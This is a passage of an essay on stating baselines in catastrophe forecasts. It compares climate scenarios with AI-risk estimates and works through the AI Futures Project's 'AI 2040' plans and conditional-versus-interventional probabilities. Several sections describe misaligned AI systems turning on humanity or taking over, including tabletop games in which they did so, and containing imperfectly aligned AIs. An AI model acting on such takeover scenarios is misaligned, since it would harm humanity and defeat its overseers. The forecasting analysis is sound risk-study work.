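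The two descriptions can both be right only if having little or no climate policy counts as usual. That became harder to maintain as governments passed climate laws and renewable energy got cheaper. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. They were concerned partly that an unreasonably bad scenario could make the goals of the Paris climate agreement look harder to reach than they are, according to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say*. This resembles the worry that readers of AI estimates will think people can't prevent a catastrophe when the estimator meant only that they won't.

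Several scientists objected to the comment. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the comment was itself misleading. By his account, Hausfather had argued that business-as-usual burning of fossil fuels would probably lead to only about 3°C of warming, rather than the usually cited 3 to 5°C. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to hausfather and peters*, defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". They had earlier argued that it tracked carbon dioxide emissions so far. Hausfather and Peters answered that intermediate scenarios from a newer set matched near-term emissions much better.

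However, matching past emissions can't settle the matter. The scenarios differ mostly in the fuels people burn later in the century, so one that fits the record so far can still be a poor forecast for 2100. A poor forecast can still be worth studying, because planners want to know what a very bad outcome would look like. The confusion came from using one name for a stress test, a world without climate policy and a prediction.

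In *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term "business-as-usual" but did not think this would change much. He has a point, since another vague term could easily take its place. Publishing separate figures and stating the assumptions behind each one is more useful.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this in its annual report on the gap between countries' emissions and their climate goals. The report states the policy assumptions behind each warming projection, so readers can tell which one is "business as usual". Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main results of the edition that UNEP published on 21 October 2026. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue. It would reach 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their pledges and then kept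 up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

The separate figures also let readers see why a number has changed. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) provides the results for the two previous years, which the table combines with those for 2026.

| Scenario | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
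| Countries carry out their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

The pledges figure fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026, but changes in countries' promises explain little of either movement. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the 2025 improvement to changes in its methods, and expected the withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The new pledges had hardly made a difference. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the latest report, blames the 2026 rise on the formal US withdrawal and on upward revisions of past emissions.

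After the American withdrawal, UNEP replaced the US pledge in its calculation with projections based on current US policies, which narrowed the gap between what countries promise and what they are doing. Mail & Guardian reported that there was otherwise little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges. Someone who followed only the gap would have seen an improvement because a large emitter had abandoned its promise.

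Changing the start date can have an even larger effect. UNEP also measures how far the pledges would leave emissions above a pathway that returns warming to 1.5°C. Earlier reports used a pathway in which countries cut emissions from 2020. They didn't, so the 2026 edition uses one in which the cuts start in 2025 and warming temporarily goes higher. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, gives both results for 2035. Countries' more ambitious pledges, which depend on conditions such as outside support, would leave annual greenhouse gas emissions 16 billion tonnes above the new pathway and 25 billion above the old one, so moving the start date reduced the shortfall by 9 billion tonnes.

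AI forecasters can copy UNEP's separate labels more easily than its calculations. UNEP can convert a law into tonnes of emissions and the tonnes into degrees, with plenty of uncertainty at each step. Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI safety, so a forecaster has to list the measures she is including and judge their effect herself. UNEP's 2.8°C is also not a prediction that current policies will continue.

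### A baseline for AI at the end of 2026

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants two figures like UNEP's, one for measures already in force and one for promises that people keep. She picks 1 October 2026 as her date and treats everything that happens afterwards as a departure. For each measure, she can ask whether it would go ahead if nobody made any new decision. A law with a start date would go ahead, but a promise that a company has to keep choosing to honour would not.

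| Measure | Measures in force | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Count controls already in place, but not an indefinite pause | Add the safeguards that OpenAI promised before resuming |
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Leave out | Leave out |
| New York's RAISE Act | Count from 1 January 2027 | Count |
| EU enforcement powers | Count, with ordinary enforcement | Count |
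| White House accord | Leave out | Count |

OpenAI's pauses are the hardest to classify. Besides the one in August, the company announced a broader pause in September, covering training and some other uses of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If the forecaster assumes that everything stays as it was on 1 October, she could be assuming that OpenAI never trains a leading model again, and her "business as usual" would include one of the strongest responses anyone has proposed. If she ignores the pauses altogether, she leaves out real changes in how the company works.

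It seems best to assume that the pause ends and that the protections in place on the chosen date remain. The additional safeguards should be treated like the promises, and future pauses belong in her all-things-considered figure. Two pauses in two months are some evidence that OpenAI will stop again after another alarming incident, but both were very recent, and they don't show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

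In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster using any later date should leave the old pledge out of both figures. If she thought the pledge was worth anything, her promises-kept figure should go up. That narrows the gap between "in force" and "promised", as the American withdrawal did for UNEP, but she shouldn't mistake the narrower gap for progress.

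New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary, so a strict freeze on 1 October would exclude it. That would be a mistake, because the legislature has already passed the law and stopping it would be a change of course. Forecasters who count the law still have to judge how much it lowers the risk, since companies may not fully comply and the plans they publish may be poor.

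The same reasoning applies to the European Union. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models from August 2026, including by fining developers. The baseline should include this power but not an unusually aggressive use of it, which officials would have to decide on later. The Act's dates are worth checking because some have changed. An amending law, which *The National Law Review* covered when it came into force in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A forecaster should use the new dates, and if she suspects that the EU will postpone them again, she can account for that in her all-things-considered figure.

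The White House accord counts as a promise. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, two days before the chosen date. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A company's signature alone wouldn't count as a measure in force, but an external auditor it had already hired by 1 October would.

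Other forecasters could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere. One who wants to know what happens if politicians lose interest might leave out every law that has not yet taken effect. That is a harsher baseline and a perfectly good one, provided she describes it. The fictional forecaster's 40% might then become:

> There is a 40% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 if AI development continues, the number of people working on AI safety stays at its level of 1 October 2026, laws passed by that date take effect on schedule, and companies fulfil none of their outstanding promises.

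This is longer than "40% by default", but a reader can tell what would count as a change.

### Signs of a badly specified baseline

A missing date is the easiest fault to spot. "If current efforts continue" meant something different in 2022, and a figure from an old essay is still conditional on the efforts under way when it was written, even if the person quoting it doesn't realise.

The meaning of "default" can also change within an argument. It can refer to what people are doing now, what the technology would do without better safeguards, or what the author expects to happen. If an author supports a claim about one of these with evidence about another, the baseline has probably shifted.

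Some baselines leave out things that people already do. RCP8.5 became less suitable as a picture of current policy as governments adopted climate measures, and a 2026 estimate that assumes no AI company ever pauses would have a similar fault. Such an estimate could still be useful if the estimator labeled it a worst case.

A baseline that mentions only safety work is also incomplete. Holding safety effort constant is much more dangerous if AI companies race ahead than if progress slows down, so the baseline has to cover what happens to AI development. A baseline that assumes development stops already includes a powerful response to the risk.

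Forecasters can test a description by giving two people the same list of real measures and asking each to mark which ones the description includes. If one counts the RAISE Act and the other doesn't, the description needs to be more specific.

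## Combining scenarios into one figure

A forecaster who has described her baseline can calculate an all-things-considered probability from it instead of guessing one directly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one outcome and one end date.
2. List the responses that might happen, including no further response, so that exactly one item on the list will turn out to be true.
3. Give each scenario a probability, making sure that they add up to 100%.
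4. Estimate the chance of catastrophe in each scenario, supposing that it is the one that happens.
5. Multiply the two numbers for each scenario and add up the results.

The last step relies on the law of total probability. If the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ do not overlap and together cover every possibility, then

P(catastrophe) = P(S₁) × P(catastrophe given S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(catastrophe given Sₙ).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Governments sign a treaty in 300 of them, and 10% of those, or 30, end in catastrophe. Of the 700 futures without a treaty, 40%, or 280, end in catastrophe. That makes 310 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, so the all-things-considered probability is 31%. If the scenarios overlapped, the forecaster would count some catastrophes twice, and if they left out some futures, she would miss any catastrophes in those.

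With only two scenarios there is a quicker way to get the same answer:

risk without the response − P(response) × (risk without it − risk with it).

In the treaty example, the combined probability is 40% − 0.3 × 30% = 31%. Catastrophe is 30 percentage points less likely in futures with a treaty (though perhaps not only because of the treaty), but this lowers the combined probability by only 9 points because the chance of a treaty is 30%.

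The all-things-considered probability is an average of the risks in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is, so it has to fall between the lowest and the highest of those risks. Someone who puts the risk at 40% without a treaty, 10% with one and 5% overall has made a mistake or has another scenario in mind.

### The five options in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a good case to try this on. It is a long, detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, but *AI 2040* recommends a course of action, called Plan A. It presents Plan A alongside four other plans that a US president might choose from after the 2028 election. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the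 project, described all five in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez from the same month.

| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| D ("do nothing" or "default") | AI companies race as fast as they can and put AI systems in charge of AI research, weapons design and robot factories |
| C ("burn the lead") | The US regulates its companies, but only as much as it can without falling behind China, which means a delay of a few months at most |
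| B | The same as C, except that the US also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | The US and China make a deal that each can verify, and development continues at a much slower pace |
| S ("shut it all down") | AI development stops |

Under Plan A, the two governments forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves and require companies to publish their research. They also build new data centres so that either side can destroy them if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people could probably keep such systems contained even if the systems' goals were somewhat wrong. Huge numbers of these AIs would then spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

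According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, the authors think there is a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He told Rodriguez that the plan would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, and that the next most likely cause is the deal breaking down. He said that under current conditions, AI systems would "more likely than not" turn on humanity.

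He also gave Rodriguez both kinds of answer, without numbers, when she asked whether people would solve the alignment problem if they had enough time. He thought they probably would if they carried out Plan A really well, but his "all-things-considered view" was that they wouldn't solve it in time, because he didn't expect them to get that far.

The 5–20% figure should have a date next to it, because Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo, reports that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

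### What Plan A does to the total

"More likely than not" could mean anything above 50%, so suppose for illustration that the risk is 60% in every future without Plan A.

| Chance of Plan A | Contribution of Plan A | Contribution of everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 15% = 0.75% | 0.95 × 60% = 57% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 15% = 1.5% | 0.90 × 60% = 54% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 15% = 3% | 0.80 × 60% = 48% | 51% |

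On these numbers, the risk is a quarter as high in a world that adopts Plan A as in one that doesn't. But the plan lowers the overall probability by only 2 to 9 percentage points, because it probably won't be adopted. A reader who saw only that Kokotajlo's overall figure was above 50% might conclude that he thinks nothing can be done, even though he believes a particular deal would make catastrophe unlikely.

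The 60% is itself an average across several very different futures, which the next table shows separately. Only the figures for Plan A come from the project, whose range includes 10%. The rest are invented.

| Scenario | Chance | Risk if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| A | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| S | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
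| Anything else | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 55.5% |

The total is the same as before, but the longer table also shows how the total changes depending on which scenarios Plan A replaces. Suppose campaigners double the chance of Plan A to 20%. If the extra 10 points all come from the full race in D, the total falls to 50%. If half come from C and half from S, it falls only to 53.5%, because a shutdown was already slightly safer than Plan A. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to want a shutdown, so Plan A could easily draw support away from it. According to the LessWrong post *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, some critics doubt that Plan A would work but hope it could build momentum for a shutdown.

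Modestly reducing the risk in a likely scenario can matter as much as a large change in the odds of an unlikely one. In the invented table, cutting the risk under C from 60% to 45% would lower the total by 4.5 percentage points, as would doubling the probability of Plan A and reducing C's by the same amount.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) used this kind of reasoning to decide where people should work. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Ryan Greenblatt as one of six co-authors of *AI 2040*. His 2025 plans use similar letters but run from A to E according to how much political will they need. In his Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety, and in D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan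 E involves almost no dedicated effort. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under A and 75% under E, so his all-things-considered figure must lie between them. Despite that gap, he concluded that most effort should go into C and D.

Greenblatt's 7% and Kokotajlo's 15% are both estimates for a decade-long international slowdown, but the two do not necessarily disagree. Greenblatt was estimating the risk of AI takeover, whereas Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" might cover more.

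### Keeping the outcome and the end date the same

The same problem affects the sum for *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" is about AI systems turning on people, but his team is nearly as worried about a few people using AI to seize power. In one of the team's tabletop games, the players made AI systems that did what they were told, and the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. If the 15% includes outcomes like that, the 60% must too, and a number that covers only loss of control is too low.

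Headlines have also given Kokotajlo's figure as 70%. Timewell, a company that analysed the interview behind one such headline, points out that he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as only one possibility. If 70% were his all-things-considered probability of the same event as the 15%, the same sum would put the risk outside Plan A at about 73% with a 5% chance of the plan, and 84% with a 20% chance. Both are "more likely than not", so his figures could be consistent, but he may never have meant them to fit together.

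The end date must also be late enough for every scenario to reach its dangerous period. Plan A works largely by delaying superintelligence, so adding up the risks only until 2035 would make the plan look very safe, because superintelligence would not exist by then.

Astral Codex Ten argues, though, that the longer people delay AI, the more time there is for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, until at some point further delay does more harm than good. A sum that counts only AI catastrophes omits these other dangers, which makes delay look safer than it is, especially for the slowest options. That omission is fine in an estimate of AI risk, but not when deciding how long to wait.

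### Where the scenarios go wrong

The multiplication is hard to get wrong. Most errors come from the list of scenarios.

Overlap is easy to miss when the scenarios have different names. Kokotajlo said that B, C and D could each be a president's first choice or the fallback after talks with China fail. A forecaster who added a row for "negotiations" would therefore count many futures twice. A row for "a pause" would overlap with Plan A, which includes a pause of about six months in 2029 and another in the late 2030s. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a "Plan A*", which might gain 15 to 30 years by restricting the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve. It's not obvious whether that plan belongs under A, under S or in its own row.

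She can assign every future to exactly one scenario by sorting with yes-or-no questions instead of names. The first question is whether the US and China have an agreement that both can verify. If they do, the future goes under S if development stops and under A if it continues. If they don't, the second question is whether American rules slow the leading companies down. If the rules don't, the future goes under D. If they do, it goes under B or C, depending on whether the US also attacks Chinese AI projects.

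Each category, however, covers more than the plan it is named after. A weak cap on computing power would count as A as long as both countries could verify it, but Kokotajlo's 15% was not an estimate for that case. Another reader of the announcement noticed that the project had not considered the US government taking over the AI companies. That future would also fall into one of the categories, but a forecaster who had never thought of it would probably misjudge that category's risk.

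The scenario people most often leave out is a half-hearted response. If the list contains only a reckless race and a well-run treaty, everything in between has to be counted as one or the other. The project's tabletop games include examples of what might be missing. Of about a hundred games, roughly ten began with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in about two of them, the governments limited computing power without checking what companies used it for, and alignment research made little progress. A few years later, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. In the other games, leaders often ordered a shutdown after a frightening incident, usually too late.

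A forecaster shouldn't turn these results into percentages, because there were only ten games and the person playing the AI systems decided whether those systems were misaligned. The results are more useful as a list of scenarios to include.

Half-hearted responses also make Kokotajlo's 15% hard to interpret. In a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, somebody writing on behalf of the team put the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040 at about 50%. (The same comment gave about 10% for a secret project building expert-level AI undetected. The two can't simply be added to get a 60% chance of failure, because both could happen to the same deal.)

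If the 15% covers every future in which the two countries adopt the plan, including those where it later falls apart, then half of those futures would contain a failed or degraded deal. The risk in that half could be at most 30%, even if lasting deals were perfectly safe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a breakdown would probably restart the race at a higher speed, but he thought this would be no worse than never having had a deal, and perhaps somewhat better. If the risk without any deal is 60%, a collapsed deal would have to at least halve that risk, which is much more than a somewhat better outcome.

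There are ways to reconcile the numbers. Most breakdowns might come late, after years of useful research, and a degraded deal might still do most of its job. Or the 15% might apply only to deals that last. In that case, if a failed deal leaves the risk at 60%, the risk once the countries have signed is

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 60% = 37.5%.

With a 10% chance of signing, the total rises only from 55.5% to about 57.8%, but the plan itself looks much less safe. The forecaster can prevent the confusion by saying whether her scenario is "the countries sign a deal" or "the countries keep one until 2040". If she means the second, she can give failed deals their own row.

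She can also count the same response twice. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI already allows for the responses he expects. Suppose a reader takes it for the risk without any response, then reasons that there is an even chance of a treaty that would halve it:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%.

The reader has counted the benefit of treaties twice, once in Ord's number and again in the sum. Double counting is harder to spot when a forecaster gives a moderate risk of catastrophe for "no treaty" because she expects companies to pause after a serious accident, and then adds a separate row for companies pausing. She can check for this by asking, for each row, what everyone else is doing in that future.

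Finally, the chance of catastrophe given a response differs from the chance that the response and the catastrophe both happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of both is 1.5%. Reporting 1.5% as the danger under Plan A would make the plan look ten times safer than Kokotajlo thinks it is.

### Working backwards from Ord's figures

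When someone has published both figures, as Ord did for total existential risk (1 in 3 under business as usual, 1 in 6 overall), the two-scenario formula can show what they must believe about the response. Rearranging it gives

P(response) = (risk without it − overall risk) ÷ (risk without it − risk with it).

Suppose that the response is all or nothing, and that a full response would reduce the risk to nearly zero. The formula then gives (1/3 − 1/6) ÷ 1/3 = 1/2, so Ord would have to think that a full response is about as likely as not.

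This is an inference, not something he said, and it depends heavily on how much a response would reduce the risk. If the response he has in mind would leave a risk of 1 in 12, he must think it has a 2 in 3 chance of happening. If it would leave a risk of 1 in 6, he must be certain it will happen.

Ord's image of a revolver from which humanity removes one of two bullets fits the last reading better than the first. It suggests a probable, middling response, not a coin toss between a complete one and none. He may also have had a spread of possibilities in mind. A 20% chance of removing both bullets, a 60% chance of removing one and a 20% chance of removing neither comes to

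0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Ord puts total existential risk at 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 all things considered. If a response can only lower the risk, these figures imply at least a 1 in 2 chance of a significant response, but they don't determine the exact chance or how much a response would lower the risk. A reader who thinks governments are very unlikely to act can't accept both figures. Because they cover all existential risks together, they don't show how likely he thinks a response to AI is.

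### A study that asked for the parts

Working backwards would be unnecessary if forecasters published the separate parts. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of them for a narrower danger in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, a toll far short of an existential catastrophe.

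| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No major new AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI has that ability, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards combined protections on the AI models with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers placing them. Based on these medians, they would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds.

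The word "baseline" could cause trouble here, because the study uses it for the 0.3%, where the AI capability is missing. The business-as-usual probability, for someone who expects the capability to arrive, is the 1.5%. The 0.4% is not an all-things-considered probability either, since it assumes that the safeguards exist. To get one, a reader has to supply the chance that companies and governments adopt them. If the capability has arrived and that chance is 80%, the annual risk is

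0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.62%.

At 20% it is 1.28%, about twice as much, so two readers who fully accept the experts' biology could still reach estimates that far apart because they disagree about politics.

This arithmetic is slightly rough because it combines medians, and the median of the experts' individual totals can differ from a total calculated from their median answers. A future survey could avoid this by also asking each expert how likely the safeguards are, calculating each expert's total, and then taking the median of those totals.

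Keeping the parts separate soon proved useful. Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but later testing with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Because the institute had asked for the risk with and without the capability, readers could use the other two rows of the table instead of the first. If it had asked only for one overall probability, it would have needed a new estimate.

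### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

A combined figure is meaningful only if the probabilities that go into it are reliable. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities aren't reliable enough for governments to act on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement. They can build up a record on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record is good evidence of their skill at predicting an event that has never happened and would happen at most once.

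Splitting a figure into parts doesn't fix this, and it can make the result look more precise than it is. The sum for Plan A replaced one guess with three and produced 57.8%, which is more precise than its inputs justify. If the risk outside Plan A could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and the plan's chance from 5% to 20%, the total could be anywhere from 27% to 86%. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is without a deal, which the calculation can't reduce.

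Breaking an overall probability into scenarios can show what people disagree about. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if AI researchers, especially at the leading companies, carry on much as they have. He also thought that regulating the research while letting it continue would not lower the risk of extinction much. He and Kokotajlo disagree about how dangerous AI is and about what an international deal on AI would achieve, so news that China was ready to sign one would barely narrow the gap between their overall probabilities.

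A diplomat who accepts Kokotajlo's 15% and the illustrative 60% but thinks a deal has a 50% chance gets a total of 37.5%, well below the 51–58% in the first table. The whole difference comes from her estimate of the chance of a deal, which news from the negotiations would settle. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also has least force against this part of the sum, because people can check forecasts of responses in a way that they can't check forecasts of extinction. Countries have signed and broken many arms-control treaties, so there is something to compare a deal with, and within a few years everyone will know whether the US and China have made one.

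The risk in each scenario remains a matter of judgement. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 1% will also reject Kokotajlo's 15% for a world with a deal, and the law of total probability cannot show that she is wrong.

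## Separating what a response does from what it reveals

"The risk of catastrophe if governments pause AI development" can mean two things. A forecaster might imagine learning that a pause has happened and consider what must have gone wrong for governments to agree to it. Or the forecaster might imagine adding a pause to the world as it is and estimate how that would change the risk.

The first forecaster estimates the probability of catastrophe among the possible worlds in which the response happens. Statisticians call this a conditional probability and write it as P(catastrophe | pause). The second estimates the probability of catastrophe if somebody brought the response about without changing how difficult the underlying problem is. This is an interventional probability, written P(catastrophe | do(pause)).

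Governments are more likely to pause AI if it has already proved dangerous, so news of a pause is evidence that AI is dangerous, even though the pause itself may reduce the risk. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home, but that is no reason to keep a sick person at home.

### A pause that looks harmful

Suppose that making AI safe is either hard or easy, and that a pause halves the risk in both cases. All the numbers are invented.

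| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is like this | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Risk without a pause | 50% | 5% |
| Risk with a pause | 25% | 2.5% |

Now imagine 4,000 equally likely futures, 2,000 of each kind.

| | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, pause | 1,200 | 300 |
| Hard, no pause | 800 | 400 |
| Easy, pause | 200 | 5 |
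| Easy, no pause | 1,800 | 90 |

To get the conditional probabilities, the forecaster looks only at the futures where a pause happens, and then only at those where it doesn't:

With a pause: (300 + 5) ÷ (1,200 + 200) = 305 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 21.8%.
Without a pause: (400 + 90) ÷ (800 + 1,800) = 490 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 18.8%.

The pause halves the risk wherever it happens, but it seems to raise the risk by 3 percentage points because it happens mostly in futures where the problem is hard. The problem is hard in 1,200 of the 1,400 futures with a pause (86%), but in only 800 of the 2,600 without one (31%).

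For the interventional probabilities, she keeps all 4,000 futures and changes only whether there is a pause. If there is one in every future, 25% of the 2,000 hard futures and 2.5% of the 2,000 easy ones end in catastrophe. If there is never one, the shares are 50% and 5%:

With a pause: (500 + 50) ÷ 4,000 = 13.75%.
Without a pause: (1,000 + 100) ÷ 4,000 = 27.5%.

This time the pause halves the risk, as it should. If governments were equally likely to pause whether the problem was hard or easy, a pause would be no evidence of how hard it was, and the conditional figures would also be 13.75% and 27.5%.

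A response can also be evidence that conditions were already favorable. Governments that are careful enough to pause may be careful in other ways, in which case the conditional figures would make the pause look more useful than it is. Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A could reflect either favorable or unfavorable conditions, since the US and China might sign a deal because they were already getting on unusually well or because AI had frightened them.

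Both kinds of figure are useful, but only the conditional ones give the correct all-things-considered probability in a weighted sum over scenarios. In the example, 795 of the 4,000 futures end in catastrophe, so that probability is about 19.9%. The interventional figures give 22.7%, because using them assumes that pauses are equally common in hard and easy worlds. Pauses actually happen mostly in the hard worlds, where they prevent the most catastrophes.

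But using the conditional figures to estimate the effect of a campaign for a pause gives the wrong answer. If campaigners made a pause 10 percentage points more likely, regardless of how difficult the problem is, the overall risk would fall by a tenth of the interventional gap, or about 1.4 points. The conditional figures would instead imply that the campaign had raised the risk by 0.3 points. The earlier estimate of the effect of doubling the chance of Plan A is therefore sound only if the risks in that table are interventional.

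The choice also affects the business-as-usual probability. If "business as usual" means no pause, the conditional reading gives 18.8%, below the all-things-considered 19.9%, as if the expected pauses increased the risk. The interventional reading gives 27.5%, which is 7.6 points above the all-things-considered figure, and that difference is the risk that the expected pauses remove. Ord's 1 in 3 makes more sense on the interventional reading, because he describes the difference between his two figures as risk that humanity will remove.

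### The same confusion in a real forecast

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a 2026 example in which the two readings differ much more. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damage. The answer was about 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced models before the end of the year, and about 8% if it didn't.

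A policymaker who saw only those numbers would wrongly think that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely. In its written explanation, the model put the chance of such a law at 1.5%, because the government and Congress were so opposed to one. It described a world with the law as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", which would cause both the damage and the law.

FutureSearch considered this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blamed the question. That seems right, since the question didn't require the forecaster to ignore why Congress had acted.

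### Markets that bet on decisions

People who design prediction markets have argued about this problem for years. In 1999 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using markets to advise on decisions, and he later named this form of government "futarchy". His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether to move troops. Traders in one market bet on whether there will be a war if the troops move, and traders in another bet on whether there will be one if they don't. The organiser refunds all bets in the market whose condition turns out to be false. The commander can compare the two prices before deciding.

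The slides already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post by Anders_H, illustrates the difficulty with an invented case in which whether Kim Jong-un still ruled North Korea affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of being elected and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Traders would then see a link between her election and an attack even if electing her had no effect on the danger.

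The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), made the criticism more forcefully. Suppose Tesla's board wants to know whether firing Elon Musk would raise the share price. Traders may think a replacement would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage the company. They would therefore bet on a lower price if he goes, even though they think firing him would in itself help.

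A market on the pause would go wrong in the same way. Traders who believed the numbers in the example would pay about 22 cents for a contract worth $1 if there is a catastrophe after a pause, and about 19 cents for the equivalent contract without one. Anyone who followed the prices would reject a measure that every trader believed would halve the risk. (The catastrophe would have to be one that leaves somebody alive to collect the winnings.)

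*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes an economic equivalent. A bailout may help an economy, but governments adopt bailouts when a crisis is coming, so traders expect worse results in worlds with a bailout. The market then rejects a useful policy because adopting it would be a sign of crisis.

### Can the market make the decision itself?

One suggested fix is to promise to do whatever the market favours, so that no official's hidden motives can affect the choice. Dynomight uses two coins to show why this isn't enough. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and traders think there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organiser tosses whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

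Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B because her bet counts only if B turns out well. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, she will win.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, revealing the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Until then, they priced B well above A, although everyone knew A was more likely to land heads.

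In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agreed that such prices would mislead anyone who took them at face value. He blamed the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. He proposed holding a market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as an option. He would also let people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know.

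In the pause example, this would work if traders had learned by then whether the problem was hard. They would price the risk at 25% with a pause and 50% without one if it was hard, or 2.5% and 5% if it was easy, so the pause would look good either way. But governments may have classified warnings, and AI companies may have unpublished test results. If traders lack that information, they would still infer some of it from a decision to pause.

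*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that markets would create misleading links even without secretive officials. If traders believe that the market approves extravagant projects only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy, and a wasteful project can win approval. The essay's mathematical model shows how large the error could be, but it assumes the link between approval and the state of the economy instead of deriving it.

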